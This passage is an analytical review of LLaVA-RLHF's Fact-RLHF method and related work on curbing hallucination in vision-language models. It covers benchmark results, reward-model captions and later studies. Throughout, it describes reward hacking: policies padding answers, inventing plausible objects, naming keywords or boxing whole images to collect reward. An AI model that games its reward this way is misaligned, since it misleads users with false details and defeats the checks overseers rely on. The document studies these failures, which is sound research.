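MMBench tests perception and reasoning with multiple-choice questions. RLHF lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 52.1 to 51.4 percent and raised the 13B model's from 57.5 to 60.1 percent. Sun and colleagues expect that RLHF will not damage the general abilities of larger models, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

On POPE, RLHF lowered the F1 score by about one point at both model sizes. F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects it finds. The paper's introduction reports an F1 of 82.7 for LLaVA-RLHF, but that is the score of LLaVA-SFT+ 7B.

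The small fall in F1 hides a more favourable result. After RLHF, the models said "yes" less often: the share fell from 47.1 to 41.8 percent at 7B and from 41.9 to 39.0 percent at 13B. Half of POPE's questions concern objects that are in the photo, so these shares and the published accuracies are enough to calculate how often each model made each kind of error:

| Model | Said "yes" to an absent object | Said "no" to a present object |
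|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 14% | 20% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 9% | 25% |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 8% | 24% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 5% | 27% |

On POPE, RLHF cut false claims that an object was present by about a third. The benchmark has around 3,000 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be noise, and it is the paper's best evidence that the training reduced any kind of hallucination. But the models also missed more objects that were there, and their overall accuracy barely changed. They became less likely to answer "yes", but there is no sign that they got better at recognizing objects.

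### What the fine-tuning data did alone

Sun and colleagues also added the human-annotated datasets to the 7B LLaVA's training one at a time, without any reinforcement learning:

| Added data | MMBench | POPE (F1) | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| VQA-v2 | 42.9 | 82.0 | 30.4 | 2.0 |
| A-OKVQA | 48.5 | 79.8 | 34.7 | 1.1 |
| Flickr30k | 37.8 | 77.6 | 46.6 | 1.5 |
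| All three | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |

The datasets' formats explain much of this. A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions helped most on MMBench, which is also multiple-choice, and VQA-v2's yes-or-no questions helped most on POPE. Together, the three datasets account for all the 7B model's improvement over LLaVA on both tests.

The VQA-v2 result raises a problem for MMHal-Bench. Adding VQA-v2 questions alone raised the MMHal-Bench score to 2.0, almost as high as the 2.05 of the finished LLaVA-RLHF 7B, but lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 81.0 to 30.4. The model had probably learned to give very short answers, which contain few false details but are of little use to anyone who wants an explanation.

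Two things in these results are hard to explain. Each dataset on its own sharply lowered the LLaVA-Bench score, yet all three together raised it. LLaVA 7B also scores 1.3 on MMHal-Bench here but 1.55 in the main results, a gap almost as large as the 0.29 that RLHF added at 7B.

### What people preferred

Three evaluators voted on answers by LLaVA-SFT+ and LLaVA-RLHF to the same questions, without knowing which model had written each answer. At 7B, they preferred LLaVA-RLHF 35 times and LLaVA-SFT+ 20 times, with 41 ties. At 13B, the count was 49 to 11, with 36 ties. Sun and colleagues calculate that chance alone would favour LLaVA-RLHF this strongly with a probability of about 2 percent at 7B and less than one in a million at 13B.

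This is good evidence that RLHF produced answers people liked better. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, since Sun and colleagues used the study to show that the answers were more helpful. The preference was also much stronger at 13B, where RLHF raised the MMHal score by only 0.10, than at 7B, where it raised the score by 0.29.

One of the paper's examples shows how an answer can seem more helpful while containing an unsupported claim. The photo shows an airport with the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and the question is where it was taken. LLaVA answers that it was taken at an airport, and LLaVA-SFT+ specifies the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF places it in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and adds that the large sign gives the airport's name.

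Sun and colleagues present this as the more helpful answer. But the slogan they quote includes only the city's name, and Houston has two major airports. George Bush Intercontinental is a reasonable guess because it is the larger one, but LLaVA-RLHF presents the name as text on the sign. The same question appears among the worked examples for the GPT-4 judge, where the answer "airport", with an acknowledgment that the exact location is unclear, counts as free of hallucination. The information given to the judge for that example doesn't include the airport's name, so GPT-4 could not have used it to check LLaVA-RLHF's claim.

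## Whether giving the reward model facts prevents reward hacking

Sun and colleagues gave the reward model captions so that the policy would find it harder to earn reward with invented details. For captions to prevent this kind of reward hacking altogether, four things would have to be true:

1. An ordinary reward model misses hallucinations because it can't make out enough of the image.
2. The captions contain what it misses.
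3. Ten thousand human comparisons are enough to teach the reward model to use the captions.
4. The policy can't gain reward from errors that the captions don't mention.

Captions give the reward model information it would otherwise lack, but they can't help it detect errors about things they don't mention. The paper's experiments also don't show how much, if any, of Fact-RLHF's small gain came from the captions.

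### How much the reward model misses

Sun and colleagues base the claim about poor vision on early experiments, but give no figures for them. They do report that the final reward model picked the answer people preferred in 65 percent of held-out comparisons, which they call close to the 69 percent agreement between labellers.

If two labellers agree on 69 percent of pairs, a perfect reward model could match anywhere from 69 to 81 percent of the labels, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If each labeller picks the better answer 81 percent of the time on every pair, two labellers agree in 0.81² + 0.19², or 69 percent of cases, and a perfect reward model would match 81 percent of the labels. If labellers instead always agree on 38 percent of pairs and toss a coin on the rest, they still agree 69 percent of the time, but a perfect reward model would match only 69 percent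 of the labels. The reward model's 65 percent accuracy also has a margin of error of about 4 points, because it comes from 500 comparisons, so the model may have been nearly as good as the labels allowed or well short of that.

Sun and colleagues' comparison of two reward models is more informative. They trained the 7B policy using plain RLHF, without captions, once with a 7B reward model and once with a 13B one, which has a larger language model and takes higher-resolution images. If poor vision were the main problem, the 13B reward model should have reduced hallucination. The LLaVA-Bench score rose from 87.8 to 93.4, but the score on MMHal-Bench, which measures hallucination, stayed at 1.8. Either the 13B model's images were still too coarse, in which case captions are a sensible remedy, or something other than vision, such as noisy labels, limited the reward model.

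### What five captions leave out

A caption that quotes the words on a taco restaurant's sign is unusually useful to the reward model. Most photos contain far more than five short captions can describe. More detailed text does seem to work as a substitute for visual input. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024) used detailed captions in place of the video, and the resulting reward scores aligned well with GPT-4V's evaluations.

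Short text works less well. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) found MMHal-Bench's written notes too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, so they had people judge the answers instead. People found hallucinations in 65.6 percent of LLaVA-RLHF's answers, while GPT-4 had found them in 57 percent of the 13B model's answers in the original paper. Fact-RLHF's reward model gets the image as well as the text, but it can rely only on the text for details it can't make out in the image.

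In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues illustrate confident descriptions of nonexistent objects with LLaVA-RLHF's answer about a photo of a black dog watching television. The answer adds two people, two remotes, a chair and a bowl, "possibly for the dog's food or water". If the policy invented the same bowl for a similar photo in training, and all five captions mentioned only the dog, the floor and the television, the bowl would not contradict any of the captions.

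The captions' silence is still weak evidence against the bowl. If the reward model starts out at even odds, and m is the chance that at least one caption would mention an object that was really there, then the chance that an unmentioned object is there is

(1 − m) / (2 − m)

Captions are a much better check on a photo's main subject than on its background. Suppose an object has a 50 percent chance of being in the photo, and m is the chance that at least one caption would mention it if it were there. For a dog in the middle of the photo, m might be 0.95, so if no caption mentions a dog, the chance that there is one falls to 5 percent. For a bowl at the edge of the room, m might be 0.2, so the chance falls only to 44 percent. These values of m are illustrative, but the difference between them is realistic.

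The reward model could learn to mark down every object that the captions omit, but it would then penalize true details along with invented ones. Fact-RLHF's length penalty already does something similar. The clause about the bowl takes about 12 tokens, which lower the reward by 0.54 points in a detailed description and by 0.13 in an answer to a general question, whether or not there is a bowl. In an answer to a reasoning question, they raise the reward by 0.03 points.

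The policy can still gain reward from an error about something the captions don't mention, if the reward model scores the added detail highly enough to outweigh the length penalty. Sun and colleagues claim only that captions protect against hallucinations "clearly not grounded" in them.

Tests of the finished model suggest that plausible background objects remained a problem. Yu and colleagues measured how often models invented ten objects common in living rooms, including books, chairs and remotes. LLaVA-RLHF's hallucination rate for these objects was 23.7 percent across all photos and 34.5 percent in photos of living rooms. LLaVA 1.5, which had no RLHF, had a higher living-room rate of 41.8 percent. Fact-RLHF could explain LLaVA-RLHF's lower rate, but the two models also differ in their fine-tuning data.

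### Whether the reward model learned to use the captions

The reward model had to learn, in a single pass through the comparisons, that people tend to reject answers that conflict with the captions. The labels were noisy and often reflected how helpful an answer was instead of whether it agreed with the captions.

Sun and colleagues don't report two simple checks that could have shown whether it did. One is to compare the accuracy of reward models with and without captions, but the paper gives only one figure, 65 percent. The other is to swap in captions from a different photo and see whether the scores change.

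The researchers used the Fact-RLHF reward model to filter LLaVA's synthetic training data. They scored the examples, removed 70, 50 or 30 percent of them, and fine-tuned LLaVA on the rest. The resulting models scored 81.2, 81.5 and 81.8 on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 81.0 without filtering. Scores on MMHal-Bench, POPE and MMBench barely changed.

Sun and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that fine-tuning on good examples provides no negative feedback, so the model never learns which of its own statements are hallucinations. Reinforcement learning does provide that feedback, so the reward model may be fine if this explanation is right. The second is that the reward model was too weak compared with the larger ones behind earlier successes such as Llama 2. That would be a more serious problem, because reinforcement learning depends on the same reward model's scores.

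Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's examples from the captions, so it was less likely to contradict them than to add details, such as the claim that everyone around the SUV was helping to pack. A reward model given the same captions would have trouble detecting these additions.

### Plain RLHF compared with Fact-RLHF

Sun and colleagues tested their method directly by training the 7B policy with and without it. All the models in this comparison start from the same fine-tuning data:

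| Training | Reward model | MMHal score | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 1.8 | 86.3 | 52.1 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 1.8 | 87.8 | 50.8 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 1.8 | 93.4 | 48.9 | 82.7 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 2.1 | 94.1 | 51.4 | 81.5 |

Fact-RLHF improved the MMHal-Bench score, while plain RLHF did not. This is the paper's best evidence for Fact-RLHF, but the gain over plain RLHF totals only 20 to 30 rating points across 96 answers, allowing for rounding. Four to six answers improving from 0 to 5 would produce that gain. The paper reports only one run of each method and gives no hallucination rate for plain RLHF. Fact-RLHF did not lower the hallucination rate compared with fine-tuning alone.

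On LLaVA-Bench, plain RLHF with the 13B reward model improved on fine-tuning by 7.1 points and Fact-RLHF by 7.8, so the captions added very little to helpfulness.

Fact-RLHF's gain on MMHal-Bench may not come from giving the reward model captions, because the method also adds a reward for correct answers and a length penalty, and no run tests these changes separately. On MMBench, plain RLHF with the 13B reward model lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and Fact-RLHF recovered 2.5 of them. The correctness reward alone could explain that recovery, because Fact-RLHF rewarded correct choices on 12,000 questions in MMBench's multiple-choice format.

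### Longer answers as a rival explanation

Sun and colleagues think that plain RLHF failed on MMHal-Bench because the policy learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. This explanation fits the tendency that led them to penalize length, but they don't report how long the answers were.

If they are right, the case for captions is weaker, because a length penalty is the obvious fix for a policy that writes too much. Plain RLHF with only that penalty added might also have reached 2.1. Testing that setup, and another with only the captions added, would have settled most of the question.

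Length also complicates the LLaVA-Bench results. The 7B model gained most on the reasoning questions, rising from 95.0 to 109.5, and Fact-RLHF gave a bonus for longer answers to those questions. The bonus can't explain the whole improvement, because plain RLHF apparently didn't have one and still reached 93.4 overall. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-4 judge may favour long answers, in which case both RLHF models could have scored higher by writing more.

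Yu and colleagues also noticed that LLaVA-RLHF gives long answers, which they call engaging but padded with sometimes unreasonable or irrelevant additions. Asked when a kitchen photo was taken, InstructBLIP answers in one sentence that it was daytime. LLaVA-RLHF takes three paragraphs to reach the same conclusion and cites the bottles, cups and bowls in the room as further evidence.

### Correcting the wrong words instead

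*RLHF-V*, from December 2023, changes the human feedback instead of the reward model. Yu and colleagues argue that choosing between two long answers is often ambiguous, because each may have its own errors, and that a single choice doesn't show which words were wrong. They had annotators rewrite the false parts of an answer and leave the rest alone. In an answer about the dog, an annotator would remove the mention of the bowl and keep the true sentences. They collected 1,400 corrected answers, with an average of 2.65 corrected segments each.

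They then trained on the corrected and original answers with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss as a reward model but replaces the score r with

β · log(π / π_ref)

Here π is the probability that the current model gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy does. Training raises the probability of the corrected answer relative to the original. Yu and colleagues also give each corrected token five times the weight of an unchanged one. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and 5 corrected ones, this raises the corrections' share of the weight from 8 percent to 29 percent (25/85).

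They compared the result with LLaVA-RLHF, using 13B versions of both. Muffin is the model that RLHF-V started from. Apart from the last row, the figures are percentages, and lower is better:

| Measure | LLaVA-RLHF | Muffin | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented common object | 38.1 | 50.5 | 12.2 |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination, judged by people | 65.6 | 68.8 | 52.1 |
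| Mixed set of 146 questions: any hallucination | 72.6 | 74.7 | 55.5 |
| Mixed set: object hallucination | 37.7 | 33.6 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA-Bench, reasoning questions (higher is better) | 111.4 | 97.7 | 91.6 |

The paper's headline figure, a 34.8 percent cut in hallucination, is the relative fall in the share of answers with object hallucinations, from 33.6 to 21.9 percent. For hallucinations of any kind, the relative cut was 26 percent. Fine-tuning on VQA-v2, one of the datasets behind LLaVA-SFT+, accounted for about half of that cut and on its own lowered the rate to 65.1 percent. It did not reduce object hallucinations, so that reduction came from the corrections.

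RLHF-V clearly hallucinated less than LLaVA-RLHF, but the comparison can't show that training on corrections works better than giving the reward model captions. The two models also differ in other ways, since RLHF-V's base model, Muffin, has a different image encoder, takes larger images and uses an older version of Vicuna. Yu and colleagues did not test LLaVA-SFT+, the model Fact-RLHF started from, so their figures don't show how much Fact-RLHF improved it.

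They also tested the feedback more fairly by training their own base model on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons. About 200 corrections lowered the hallucination rate as much as those comparisons did. This is good evidence that a model learns more from each correction than from each comparison, though the test did not include Fact-RLHF's caption-assisted reward model. Their method worked less well on LLaVA, where it cut the hallucination rate by only a relative 5.9 percent.

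### Later tests of the principle

Later work tests the wider idea that a reward is harder to hack when it draws on reference information. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusal. Another version also matched keywords against a reference answer, and a further version added keyword checks for visual evidence. A much larger Qwen3-VL model then judged what share of the answers were reward hacking:

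| Model size | Form only | With reference answer | With visual keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The reference answer helped at every size, although a reward that favours refusal is easy to improve on. Adding the visual keywords made hacking more common at every size. A model could satisfy the check by naming objects, whether or not it had identified them in the image. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar trick in models that learn to locate objects, which draw a box around the entire image to score a hit.

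Fact-RLHF's reward model is less crude than a keyword check, because it learns from human choices how the captions bear on an answer. Yao and colleagues found that a better checker can make visual evidence useful. The hacking rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent when a vision-language model checked the evidence. But the questions were about charts, and the model that checked the evidence in training also served as the final judge, so part of the improvement may reflect training towards that judge's preferences. All of these rewards were also automated, so the results apply only indirectly to a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

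*ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Fact-RLHF by giving the reward model a full worked solution instead of only the final answer. In one example, the policy is asked how many horses are in a photo. It correctly answers four, but overlooks a horse on the far left and invents one behind a fence. A check of the final answer would accept this response, but the reward model, which has a solution to compare it against, identifies the invented horse.

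Lu and colleagues measured the effect on 30,000 answers that reached the right result through faulty reasoning. They used two sizes of judge:

| Information given to the judge | 32B judge | 235B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 46% caught | 51% caught |
| Final answer | 50% caught | 55% caught |
| Full solution | 82% caught | 82% caught |

Making the judge seven times larger helped much less than giving it the solution, which supports the idea behind Fact-RLHF. But the 82 percent is probably too high, because the test set excluded errors that the solution didn't help to expose. Lu and colleagues built the set from answers that their solution-assisted 32B reward model had rejected, keeping only those that the 235B model also rejected.

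They also tested the effect of the extra information separately, which the LLaVA-RLHF paper did not do. Replacing the full solution with only the final answer, and changing nothing else, lowered the trained model's average over eight benchmarks from 66.7 to 64.7. Its score on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucination, fell from 64.2 to 63.1. The extra information helped, but its effect on hallucination was small. A worked solution also gives the reasoning for a particular question, whereas a COCO caption describes a photo in general terms.

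*Ground What You See* (Pan, Gan and colleagues, 2026) has the policy write its own caption before answering, and rewards it if a separate language model can answer the question correctly from that caption alone. This requires questions with known answers, but not the human captions that LLaVA-RLHF gives its reward model.

In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on POPE from 84.4 to 83.6, and on VideoHallucer, a test of hallucination in video, from 46.5 to 42.3. Their full method, which also changes how training selects and balances examples, reached 88.7 and 50.8. Without the caption reward it reached 86.6 and 48.6, so the reward added about two points on each test. Like Fact-RLHF, however, the caption reward can fail to penalize invented details. If the question is what the dog is watching, a caption with an invented bowl still leads to the right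 answer and earns the full reward.
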